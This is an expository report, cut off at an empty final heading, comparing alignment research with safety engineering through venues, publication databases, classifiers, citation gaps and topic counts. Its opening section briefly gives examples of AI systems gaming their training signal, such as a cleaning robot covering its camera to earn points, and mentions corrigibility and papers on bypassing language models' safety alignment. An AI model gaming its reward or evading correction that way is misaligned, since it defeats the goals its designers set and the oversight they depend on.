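# How far apart alignment research and safety engineering are: venues, citations, authors and terms

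## The two research traditions and where they publish

Alignment research and safety engineering both try to keep technical systems from causing harm, and people in both fields call their work "safety", but the fields developed separately. Safety engineering developed around aircraft, weapons, railways and industrial plants, and its practitioners held their first conference on system safety in 1965. Alignment research is younger and belongs to machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

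One can measure, at least roughly, how far apart the fields are today from what they publish, but this requires defining each one. The alignment literature is work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and values, and it appears at machine-learning conferences, as preprints and on online forums. The safety-engineering literature is work on preventing harm from engineered systems, and it appears at venues for safety, reliability and dependability. Counting papers also requires choosing a corpus, or set of documents, to represent each literature.

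### What alignment researchers study

Alignment researchers study how to get a system to do what its designers mean when nobody can write down completely what they mean. A machine-learning system learns to do well on a signal, such as a score or human ratings, but that signal can be a poor measure of the goal. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points when its camera sees no dirt can earn them by covering the camera. A system can also learn the wrong thing from a good signal. If a video game agent always finds its coin at the right-hand end of the level, it may learn to run right, and nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. Alignment researchers also ask how people can supervise a system whose work they can't check, and whether a system would let its operators correct it or switch it off (corrigibility).

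A typical piece of alignment research starts as a post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, linked discussion sites where readers comment and vote. If the authors then run experiments or prove something, they write a preprint, a full paper that referees have not yet approved, and post it on the public repository arXiv. They may then submit it to one of the large machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Referees there judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Many pieces skip some of these steps. Some ideas remain forum posts, and AI companies publish research on their own websites.

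This makes the literature awkward to collect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety, a wider category than alignment. In November 2023 they searched two large databases and found 2,666 candidate papers. They added 117 by following references outward from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening. They say that work in the field often appears first in preprint repositories and that the two forums are central platforms for parts of it, but they left the forums out. When they sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed, the largest group was about noisy or unusual data and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which includes work on corrigibility. Some of that imbalance probably comes from the search terms, since "robust" brings in many papers about noise, and some from alignment researchers publishing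 in places the databases don't cover.

### What safety engineers study

A safety engineer starts from the harm a system could do and asks what evidence would show that the risk is low enough. Safety engineers rely mainly on four concepts. A car's electronic braking system, in which a computer reads the pedal and controls the brakes, can illustrate all four.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. Loss of braking force in a moving car is a hazard because it may kill someone at a crossing, even though it hurts nobody on an empty road. Hazard analysis is the organised search for such states and their causes. For the brakes, engineers ask what would happen if the pedal sensor stuck or the computer sent its command half a second late.

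Dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. A car's brakes are dependable if the driver has good reason to expect every press of the pedal to slow the car, even after one component has failed.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its safety claims. A car manufacturer might gain it by disabling parts of the braking system and recording whether the car still stops within the promised distance.

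A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the brakes, it would start with the claim that they are acceptably safe for passenger cars on public roads and work down, step by step, to the tests and analyses that support that claim.

Safety engineering usually studies the whole system. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes safety as a system-level concept and points to two standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 (the latter for road vehicles). Both require engineers to analyse hazards and risks, document the design, and verify each component, then the integration of the components, then the finished system. Alignment research more often studies a single trained model. The difference matters in practice because a car with a faultless brake controller can still be unsafe,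 for example if drivers misread its warning light.

### The engineering venues

EWICS TC7, a European committee on industrial computer systems, founded the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security (SafeComp) in 1979. SafeComp's *Call for Papers* for 2026 covers the development, assessment, operation and maintenance of safety-critical computer systems in fields such as railways, cars, space and aviation. Authors can submit research papers or reports of practical experience, each up to 14 pages long. At least three members of the programme committee review each submission, and they know who the authors are. The committee includes people from Siemens, Hitachi Rail, Volvo and NASA, as well as academics from York, Toulouse and Stockholm. Springer publishes the conference papers in one volume of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science series and the workshop papers in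 another, according to a leaflet from SafeComp (2025).

SafeComp is a small, single-track conference. Its *Conference Scientific Program* for September 2026 lists 23 papers in ten sessions, plus 30 position papers. Eight workshops take place the day before, including the 13th SASSUR, on system assurance, and the ninth WAISE, on artificial intelligence safety engineering. NeurIPS, by comparison, accepts several thousand papers a year. This difference in size affects every later count, because if alignment researchers chose their references at random from the two venues combined, hardly any would be to SafeComp papers.

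The International System Safety Society, a non-profit body for safety professionals, runs the International System Safety Conference (ISSC) and publishes the *Journal of System Safety*. The conference descends from a 1965 meeting in Seattle, which Boeing and the University of Washington organised for about 300 people from industry, the military and academia. The society counts its own conferences from 1973. Training is a large part of the conference's purpose, and the society's *Welcome to the 37th International System Safety Conference*, from 2019, describes it as a training conference with papers, workshops, tutorials and posters for everyone from novices up.

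The International System Safety Society's events draw mostly practitioners, many of them from defence and aerospace. For its 2026 Summit and Training, Mutuel (2026) submitted a session, *Developing a Software System for the Department of War*, in which presenters from the US Army, Navy and Air Force covered what to expect from the military's software safety reviewers. At the same event, Huffman, Green and Menifee (2026), in *Application of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, applied a hazard analysis method to the battery of a NASA electric aircraft concept. Attendance has been a worry for some time. Jones, in *The International System Safety Society and the International System Safety Conference*, blamed tight budgets, the loss of younger members and an impression that the society no longer filled a niche of its own. Publications are an incomplete measure of the field because much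 system-safety knowledge belongs to people whose jobs do not require them to publish.

DSN, the IEEE/IFIP International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks, is more academic. It covers both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. For the 2024 edition, DSN invited regular papers of 11 pages and shorter practical reports and tool descriptions. Review was double-blind, and authors whose papers passed the first round could submit a revised version with a rebuttal. The IEEE Computer Society publishes the proceedings. Authors could post a preprint, but only under a different title from the submission, so bibliometric software that matches papers by title may count one work as two.

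Much of DSN is now computer security, despite the word "dependable" in its name. DSN's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 lists about 65 papers in the research track, many of them on software vulnerabilities, malware, blockchains and faulty memory chips. Only one title contains the word "safety", and that paper is about bypassing the safety alignment of language models. Another title refers to "aligning" software versions, so a keyword search would need to distinguish this sense from AI alignment.

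The International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE) invites research papers, experience reports (preferably written by researchers and practitioners together), and papers on tools and datasets. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* promises every submission three independent double-blind reviews and a summary review by a senior board member. Accepted papers go into IEEE's digital library, Xplore, and on to indexing services. The topics include testing and certification of AI components, including the large general-purpose models that alignment researchers also study.

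The remaining outlets are two peer-reviewed journals, *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. The first publishes more on accidents, human behaviour and organisations, and the second more on mathematical models of failure and risk in technical systems. Publication databases differ in how well they cover all these outlets, and they cover the forums worst.

### Four kinds of distance

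"Far apart" can mean several things, and each calls for its own data.

Distance in topics is how much the papers differ in subject, which an analyst can estimate by comparing titles and abstracts. Distance in citations depends on whether researchers in each field cite work in the other, and it can differ by direction because engineers may cite alignment papers that never cite their work. Distance in people depends on how many researchers publish in both fields or write papers with someone from the other field. Distance in words arises when the fields use different terms for the same thing or the same term for different things.

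Work can be close to alignment research in topic and citations but use terms differently from traditional safety engineering. The survey by Mohseni and colleagues is an example. It notes that a model learns from training data and not from a formal specification, so its behaviour may depart from what its designers wanted. This is nearly the alignment problem, though the survey puts it under "design specification" and calls the result unintended functionality. The survey cites engineering standards as well as machine-learning papers, including one that names alignment as a research problem. But it defines a model's dependability as its ability to minimise prediction error on test data, whereas an engineer who calls a braking system dependable means that its service can be trusted. A brake controller with tiny prediction errors could still belong to a system that nobody should trust. The word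 "safety" causes similar confusion. A study that looked only at reference lists would miss these differences in meaning.

### Work that belongs partly to both

Much research falls between the two literatures, so membership is better treated as a matter of degree.

Safe reinforcement learning is one such area. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. The "safe" variety adds limits the agent must respect, such as a minimum gap to the car in front. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of the papers they studied. Safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters, focused on controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. They see this cluster as a direct counterpart of control theory and systems engineering, and they take the whole map as a reason to see AI safety as an extension of older safety practice.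 The subject matter is similar, but a map of shared terms cannot show whether the people in that cluster have read any safety engineering or worked with a safety engineer.

Research on the assurance of machine learning lies between the two traditions and comes from safety engineering. It exists because established safety methods fit learned software badly. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of car safety by Salay and colleagues, which found that about 40% of software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models. They also complain of a "missing connection" between machine-learning research and established safety principles. Some engineers are now trying to make that connection. The 2026 programme of SafeComp includes a session on the safety of AI-based systems and a position paper on uncertainty in general-purpose AI.

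How far apart the two fields appear can depend on how an analyst classifies papers that fall between them, such as those on safe reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical corpus, the core alignment papers contain 1,000 references, 5 of them to safety-engineering venues. The cross-citation rate, the share of one literature's references that point to the other, is then 0.5%. If the analyst also counts as alignment a batch of safe reinforcement learning papers with another 1,000 references, 200 of them to safety-engineering venues, the rate rises to 205 in 2,000, or about 10%. The analyst can report the rate both with and without the middle group, or give each paper a weight, such as 0.6 alignment and 0.4 safety engineering. Weighting avoids a hard border, but the analyst then has to justify the weights.

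## What publication databases contain and what they miss

Measuring the four kinds of distance requires data on each paper's venue, text, references and authors. No database is known to supply all of this for both literatures. Analysts therefore combine several, and their choices in doing so can change the measured distances.

### What each source holds

A common starting point is dblp, a free bibliography of computer science that began at the University of Trier. It lists papers by conference, journal and author, which makes it useful for studying venues and people. For example, a user can list everything NeurIPS published in a given year. It is of little use for studying topics or citations, because it holds no abstracts and, according to an older version of its help pages, reproduced reference lists for only a small selection of publications.

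For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) had to work around the missing abstracts. They studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, not the one between alignment and safety engineering, but used many of the same venues. They took the 2020 to 2025 records of seven conferences from dblp and looked for the abstracts in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview. They found abstracts for 48,604 of 49,725 papers (97.7%). Coverage was 99.5% for ICLR and 94.8% for NeurIPS, which accounts for 801 of the 1,121 papers that still had no abstract. A keyword search can cover only the titles of those 1,121 papers. No comparable figure seems to exist for SafeComp.

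OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free catalogues of research from all disciplines. Scopus and Web of Science are their older commercial counterparts. All four are citation databases, meaning they record which papers cite which. Free citation data is fairly recent. In January 2018, only half of the publications registered with Crossref, an agency that issues permanent identifiers for papers, had open reference lists (Schenkel, 2018). OpenReview is a website where conferences run peer review. It keeps some rejected papers, so an analyst has to filter papers by acceptance decision.

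Scopus covers at least part of both literatures. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched it for work on AI safety and found 17 documents from the NeurIPS proceedings and 50 from Lecture Notes in Computer Science. That Springer series publishes the proceedings of SafeComp and many other conferences, so it is unclear whether any of the 50 came from SafeComp.

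Some organisations merge databases to fill the gaps. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and two other sources into a Merged Academic Corpus of more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* reports that 25% of the merged articles still have no venue, 51% have no abstract and 21% have no author. These percentages cover every discipline and many languages. Records for recent machine-learning papers are much more complete, as the figures from Roytburg and Miller show.

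Forum posts have to be collected separately. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) built a dataset from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and arXiv for *Researching Alignment Research*.

The table lists what each source contains. The last column shows which of six outlets each source is confirmed to cover: ICLR, NeurIPS, SafeComp, SafeComp's workshop volumes, the system safety conference ISSC and the Alignment Forum. Coverage of outlets not named there is unconfirmed, as is anything marked with a question mark.

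| Source | Venue names | Abstracts | Reference lists | Author identifiers | Confirmed outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dblp | Yes | No | Few | Yes | ICLR, NeurIPS |
| OpenAlex | ? | For some papers | ? | ? | None |
| Semantic Scholar | ? | For some papers | ? | ? | None |
| Scopus | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | NeurIPS |
| Web of Science | ? | ? | ? | ? | None |
| OpenReview | ? | For some papers | ? | ? | None |
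| Merged Academic Corpus | 75% of articles | About half of articles | From most of its sources | For some authors | None |
| Kirchner and colleagues' collection | ? | ? | ? | ? | Alignment Forum |

A question mark means "unknown", not "no". Citation databases could hardly work without reference lists, but it is uncertain how complete those lists are for small venues. The most likely gaps are SafeComp's workshops and ISSC. An analyst can check this by looking up every title in the programme of a SafeComp from a few years ago and noting which records have an abstract and a full reference list.

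### How records go wrong

One paper can have several records: a preprint, a conference version and sometimes a journal version. Software has to identify these as the same work. ETO compares titles, abstracts, reference lists and DOIs (permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers). It treats two records as one article if they match on any two of these, or on one plus either the year or the authors' surnames. It also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical.

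DSN's rule that a preprint must have a different title makes it harder to match a preprint to its published version. If the authors keep the same abstract, the abstract and the surnames together still identify the pair. If they also rewrite the abstract and add references after review, none of the four items matches. The paper then counts twice, and its citations may be split between the two records. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv, partly to avoid such double counting and partly because preprints have not gone through peer review. This prevents the double counting but also excludes the alignment research that exists only as preprints.

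Missing venue names are a more serious problem for safety engineering, because the venue is often the best sign that a paper belongs to the field. A paper about a brake controller may not have "safety" in its title. When sources disagree about the venue, ETO keeps the name that comes last alphabetically, a rule it calls "semi-arbitrary". SafeComp's main volumes are titled *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*. If one source lists a paper under that title and another lists it under "Lecture Notes in Computer Science", ETO keeps the series name, and a search for SafeComp papers will miss it.

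Searching by acronym causes other errors. DSN is also NASA's Deep Space Network of radio antennas, so a text search for "DSN" mixes dependability research with radio engineering. The Irish Signals and Systems Conference appears to use "ISSC" as well, though this is unconfirmed. Conferences also change their acronyms. Roytburg and Miller call a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency FAccT in their text but list it under its former acronym, FAT, in their table of abstracts. It is safer to choose venues by a database's internal code for the conference series, if it has one, and to read a sample of the titles.

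Some documents have no record in a publication database. ETO links papers using citation lists from its sources, and these lists cover only citations to other articles in the same source. An engineer who cites the standard IEC 61508, or an alignment researcher who cites a forum post, may be citing something with no record. For example, the paper by Roytburg and Miller cites an Alignment Forum post about kinds of misalignment. A database without forum posts would lose that citation, which can distort any citation rate calculated from the database. Missing records also hide some contact between the fields. An alignment paper that cites the car standard ISO 26262 has drawn on safety engineering, but the link may never appear in the data.

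Other work is never public. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a website of publication statistics, warns that military and commercial research may not be written up in open sources, or at all. This matters for system safety because of its ties to defence and aerospace. It also matters for alignment. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the older alignment organisations, had decided not to publish most of its work.

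Database software may wrongly merge two people who have the same name, or split one person who publishes under two versions of a name. By the end of March 2020, dblp had bibliographies for almost 2.5 million scientists, some with identical names. Its data format requires every person to have a different name, so it adds a four-digit number to tell namesakes apart. The dblp team has no accuracy figure of its own but quotes an independent study that rated dblp as highly accurate at telling authors apart, with a caveat.

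Surnames and initials are much less reliable. Azmi and colleagues credit nine publications each to "Huang, X." and "Zhao, X.", and readers can't tell from the table alone whether each name refers to one person. Such mistakes are a particular problem when measuring the distance between two fields, because few people publish in both. Software would create a false link between the fields if it merged a machine-learning researcher with a railway engineer of the same name, and it would remove a real link if it split someone who works in both into two people. Analysts should therefore check by hand every author who seems to publish in both fields, which is practical if there are only a few dozen.

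### Turning forum posts into a corpus

Leaving the forums out would remove much of the alignment literature. Juric and colleagues observed in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting AI safety research appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

Kirchner and colleagues showed that forum posts can be analysed alongside papers. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 28,252 from LessWrong and 707 papers from arXiv. They then converted each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. Embeddings can be used to compare a post with a paper even though the post has no abstract, keywords or formal reference list. A clustering program sorted the texts into five groups by subject.

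They also trained a classifier to recognise alignment research. It reached an AUC of 0.75, which means it has a 75% chance of scoring a randomly chosen relevant document above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1. The classifier can suggest documents for a person to read, but it makes too many mistakes to select a corpus without human review.

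The number of arXiv papers in the dataset appeared to fall after 2019 because of how the team had collected papers, not because research declined. Someone using the same data to track the distance between alignment and another field could easily mistake such a gap for a change in the field.

Analysts also have to decide how much of LessWrong to include. LessWrong has about 40 times as many posts in the collection as arXiv has papers, and many of those posts have nothing to do with AI. If an analyst counted each post the same as a paper, the "alignment literature" would be mostly forum discussion, and its average distance from safety engineering would depend on what people discuss on LessWrong. Restricting the corpus to the Alignment Forum avoids most of this problem, but posts would still outnumber papers by three to one. Analysts can get around this by calculating each measure separately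 for posts and papers.

Such a collection also needs upkeep. In September 2022, a group of software engineers called Alignment Ecosystem Development was starting a project to make an alignment research dataset searchable, according to *AI Alignment Literature* (2022). No similar collection is known for the tutorials and practitioner sessions at system safety conferences, so informal work in alignment is much easier to study than informal work in system safety.

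### Counting "AI safety" papers

Even with perfect records, an analyst has to decide which papers belong to a field. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compares four ways to do this for AI as a whole: keyword searches, a database's subject labels, a classifier trained on arXiv's categories, and clusters of related papers. The choice of method greatly changes the count for AI safety, which is wider than alignment and has no agreed boundary.

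The largest counts come from ETO, whose *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO counts an article if it has an English title or abstract, one classifier marks it as AI research and another marks it as AI safety.

ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values and the testing of deployed systems. It excludes research agendas, studies of AI safety research itself and most work on privacy. ETO made the definition broad to cover many plausible ideas of what AI safety is.

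To train the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers also marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on keywords or other patterns in an article's title, abstract, venue or date. They used these rules to give rough labels to a larger set that included 15,000 unread articles, and trained the final classifier on those labels. In tests, human readers had marked 73.1% of the articles it identified as AI safety the same way (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the articles they had marked as AI safety (its recall).

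If those rates held for the whole corpus, about 8,000 of the 30,000 articles would not belong, and the classifier would have missed about 5,500 that did. The corrected total would be around 27,500, not far from the original, but a study of citations or authors needs the right articles as well as roughly the right number. The rates may well be worse in practice, because the test articles came from a set chosen partly for its likely relevance to safety.

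ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. If the figures for earlier years had not changed, more than 15,000 of those would have to be from 2023, over half the total for the previous six years. ETO did find an especially big jump in 2023, but databases also keep adding older papers for years, so part of the increase may be earlier papers that were added late.

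ETO's latest edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation. ETO puts these at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all. The previous edition put the American share at 30%, or about 13,500 articles, so the American count fell even though the total grew by about a quarter. The decline may be real, but between the two editions ETO also revised its data on where authors work, as its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains. Comparing editions of the same database can therefore be misleading, and a study of change over time should use a single download.

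Azmi and colleagues used a much narrower rule. They searched Scopus for documents from 1995 to 20 June 2025 with the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and analysed 608. These may be close to everything the search returned, because they include an erratum and 15 conference reviews, although Azmi and colleagues describe them as only the most cited. For 2017 to 2022, the set contains 190 documents, while ETO counted about 30,000, roughly 160 times as many.

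Most of the gap probably comes from the search phrase, since a paper on robustness or explainability can qualify for ETO's count without mentioning "AI safety". The phrase can also let in papers that few people would call AI safety research, such as a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries, which is among the 20 most cited documents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 preprint that set out much of the field's technical agenda, is not on that list even though its title contains the phrase, most likely because it was never a journal article or conference paper. The study also reports its total citations inconsistently, as 3,971 in one place and 6,071 in another, and only the first figure fits its average of 6.53 per paper.

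In early 2020, Juric and colleagues searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 with 13 separate queries. One was for "AI safety" or "safe AI", and the others covered topics such as explainability, reward hacking and safe exploration. They adjusted each query on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant, then ran it on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They give no overall total, but "machine learning" appears as a keyword 3,052 times in their results, so the set was probably several times larger than the Scopus study's, even though it ended five years earlier. Decision trees and fuzzy systems appear about 1,000 times each, which suggests that the explainability queries returned many papers on ordinary machine learning.

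These rules would also give different estimates of the distance between alignment research and safety engineering. ETO's definition covers the testing and verification of AI systems, so it would include many papers from SafeComp's workshop on AI safety engineering. An analyst who used ETO's selection as the alignment literature would count some safety engineers as alignment researchers, making the fields look closer than they are. This mistake is easy to make because ETO's *Documentation* for a separate tool explains how to apply the same labels to OpenAlex records.

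The Scopus study has the opposite weakness, since it would miss a safety engineer who wrote about machine learning assurance without using either phrase. "Safety engineering" is a keyword on 52 of its 608 documents, but Scopus's indexers may have added it, as they seem to have added other keywords like "Article" and "Human". Juric and colleagues tried to cover verifiability, the topic on their list closest to safety engineering, but gave up because they could not write a query that returned mostly relevant papers.

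## What safety topics each group of venues publishes

Few studies directly compare the safety topics that engineering venues and machine-learning venues publish. The closest comparison covers 2015 to 2020, and newer counts each cover only one group of venues.

### A survey of both sides, 2015 to 2020

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), who work on safety at McMaster University in Canada, suspected that engineers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than anyone was checking whether the results were safe. They set out to test this in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* If they were right, there should be more papers on using machine learning in such systems than on the safety of the systems that use it.

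They chose five safety venues, including SafeComp, ISSRE, *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. They added five software-engineering venues and six machine-learning venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched each venue for titles combining a safety word ("safety", "certification", "assurance" or "risk") with a machine-learning term. They then read abstracts, introductions and finally whole papers, and added a few relevant papers they already knew. This left 140 papers, which they sorted into three classes. The first class covers the use of machine learning to build part of a safety-critical system, such as a pedestrian detector for a car. The second covers the safety of systems that contain machine learning, including what evidence would show that the detector is good enough. The third covers machine learning as a tool for safety analysis, for instance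 to find patterns in helicopter accidents.

| Venues | Building safety-critical systems | Safety of systems containing machine learning | Tool for safety analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 (18%) | 15 (19%) | 51 (64%) |
| Software engineering | 4 (16%) | 7 (28%) | 14 (56%) |
| Machine learning | 23 (43%) | 19 (36%) | 11 (21%) |

The safety venues mostly published papers that use machine learning as a tool. The machine-learning venues published slightly more papers than the safety venues on whether systems containing machine learning are safe (19 to 15), the question that worried Askarpour and colleagues. Across all the venues, they found almost no gap between work on building such systems and work on examining their safety, although they had expected one. They attribute this partly to a rise in safety papers in 2020 and say they would have been right before then.

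They still concluded that machine-learning and software-engineering researchers "tend to ignore" the effect of machine learning on safety. The counts by themselves do not support this, but the size of the venues supports it somewhat. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 6,370 papers in 2019 and 2020 alone, so 19 papers from six venues over six years is a tiny fraction of their output.

The shares in the table also give a rough measure of how far apart two groups of venues are in topic. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in the three classes. It is 0% if the groups have the same mix of topics and 100% if they have no topic in common. Between the safety and machine-learning venues, the differences are about 26, 17 and 43 percentage points, so the distance is 43%. Between the safety and software-engineering venues, it is 9%. But the three classes are broad,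 so two groups with similar shares can still publish work on quite different things.

### How far to trust the survey

The survey's counts for the three groups of venues add up to 41, 41 and 76 papers in the three classes, but Askarpour and colleagues give totals of 38, 36 and 74. Papers that belong to two classes can't explain the mismatch, because they would raise both sets of totals equally. The largest gap, five papers, is in the class on the safety of systems containing machine learning. If all five extra papers were counted at the machine-learning venues, the true count there is 14, one fewer than at the safety venues. The machine-learning venues' lead of 19 to 15 is therefore too small to rely on, although the class would still make up a larger share of their papers than of the safety venues' papers (29% against 19%).

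Some papers have nothing to do with harm. Of the eight from ICML, two are about "safe screening rules" for regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others. A screening rule discards variables before the main calculation, and it is "safe" if discarding them cannot change the answer. In a third ICML paper, on "safe" semi-supervised learning, the word probably means that adding unlabelled data will not make the model less accurate. All three are classed as building safety-critical systems. Removing them would reduce that class from 23 papers to 20 at the machine-learning venues and leave the other two classes unchanged. The safety venues also have some odd entries, such as a paper on "safe auto insurance operations".

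The definition of machine learning causes more trouble. Askarpour and colleagues' search terms included Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by probabilities, and Markov processes, which describe how a system moves between states such as "working" and "failed". Reliability engineers used both long before the current wave of machine learning. Of the papers listed from *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, 23 (nearly half) have "Bayesian" or "Markov" in the title. Their subjects include gas pipelines, hydropower dams and ships hitting ice. The survey therefore probably overstates how much the safety venues published on machine learning as an alignment researcher would understand it. Excluding, for illustration, 20 of the 51 papers on safety analysis would reduce the distance between safety and machine-learning venues from 43% to 31%.

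The venues also don't separate the two communities cleanly. The survey treats papers from a workshop at IJCAI, a general AI conference, as machine-learning papers. One of them, by McDermid, Jia and Habli, presents a framework for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. Habli also co-wrote five of the SafeComp papers in the survey.

Only a handful of the papers from machine-learning venues are alignment research. Two papers from the IJCAI workshop are about keeping an agent from causing unwanted side effects, and one from NeurIPS is about agents that people can safely interrupt. Many of the others are about safe reinforcement learning or proving that a neural network will withstand small changes to its input. The 43% therefore measures the distance between safety engineering and machine-learning safety research in general, and alignment research could be closer to safety engineering or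 further from it.

### Research on self-driving vehicles

Askarpour and colleagues suspected that their search had missed many papers on building safety-critical systems that may never mention safety. They added two vehicle conferences, the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium and the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, and searched them for machine-learning terms alone, because they judged that safety always matters in such work.

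This time they found no papers on the safety of systems containing machine learning in six years of the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and only a couple at the transportation conference. They concluded that the gap they had feared exists at least in transportation and might exist in other industries. But researchers who study the safety of self-driving cars may publish elsewhere. At least five of the survey's SafeComp papers have automated or autonomous driving in the title. The low counts could reflect either neglect or a division of labour between venues, and only citations could show whether the people building the cars read the SafeComp papers.

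Safety researchers at the University of São Paulo found a similar imbalance. For *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019) searched seven databases for papers on safety, AI and autonomous vehicles and kept 59, none later than April 2018. They judged that 48 of these (81%) presented AI as reducing safety risks and 11 (19%) as increasing them.

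The optimistic and worried papers cover different subjects. Of the 48 optimistic papers, 21 are about sensors and perception, such as detecting lanes, pedestrians or speed bumps, and 13 are about navigation and control. Of the 11 worried papers, five are about testing, validation or other ways of predicting faults, four are about ethics and policy, and two are about dependability and trust.

Nascimento and colleagues say that the optimists come especially from the AI community and vehicle manufacturers, and the doubters mainly from the system safety community. They did not measure this, so it is not direct evidence of a split between the two literatures. They sorted the papers by impact, topic, technique, problem, findings and suggestions for future work, but not by the authors' community. The ratio of 48 to 11 is also weak evidence of considered opinion, because someone who has built a pedestrian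 detector has good reason to present it as a safety improvement, whether or not they have studied what happens when it fails.

### Safety papers at the machine-learning conferences since 2019

A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers the machine-learning side in more detail. It used a language model to classify every main-conference paper from ICLR and ICML between 2019 and 2026, and from NeurIPS between 2019 and 2025, a total of 55,794 papers. From the title and abstract, the model put each paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

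The model labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The biggest proportional jump in recent years was from 101 safety papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

The method finds far more papers than a title search. For 2019 and 2020, Askarpour and colleagues list ten papers from these three conferences, including the two on screening rules, while the language model found 35. Part of the difference comes from a broader definition of safety, as it did with ETO's count.

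Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers (28%). Alignment training has 457 (20%), and adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, has 298 (13%). Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286 (12%). These four topics make up nearly three-quarters of the safety papers. Some topics that are widely discussed on the alignment forums hardly appear. Control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm, has nine papers.

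None of the 17 topics is hazard analysis, assurance or safety cases. Each safety paper gets exactly one topic, so a paper on a safety case for a language model would go under another topic, perhaps policy and governance or dangerous-capability evaluations. It might also be put in the reliability class and not counted as AI safety. We therefore can't tell from the data how many such papers the conferences published.

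The missing labels suggest that the team did not consider these major topics in AI safety. The same topics are central at SafeComp. Its 2025 volume of main-conference papers, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, has a section on safety arguments and safety cases. In 2026, SafeComp had a session on hazard analysis practice, and 9 of its 30 position papers had "assurance" or "safety cases" in the title.

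An analyst could fix this with fairly little work, because the team has published its code and prompts. Adding the three missing topics and running the classifier on both the machine-learning conferences and SafeComp would make the two sides comparable, but nobody appears to have done so.

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Robustness is probably closer to what safety engineers work on, since it deals with failures such as a car's camera misreading a road sign that has a few stickers on it. If so, safety research at these conferences may have moved away from engineers' topics as it grew. But the interpretability counts are uncertain, because the classifier has to separate interpretability from explainability, which belongs to a different class, and the team calls such boundaries fuzzy. The team refined the classifier's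 prompt by trial and error and reports no accuracy figures like those ETO published for its own classifier.

Most of the growth came from people outside the organisations usually associated with AI safety. The team searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) in 2026. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change the result much. Some of the newcomers may have a background in safety engineering, but the data does not include their backgrounds.

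These figures exclude preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, so the team presents them as a record of how safety fits into mainstream machine-learning research, not as a survey of the whole field.

### Language models at SafeComp and DSN

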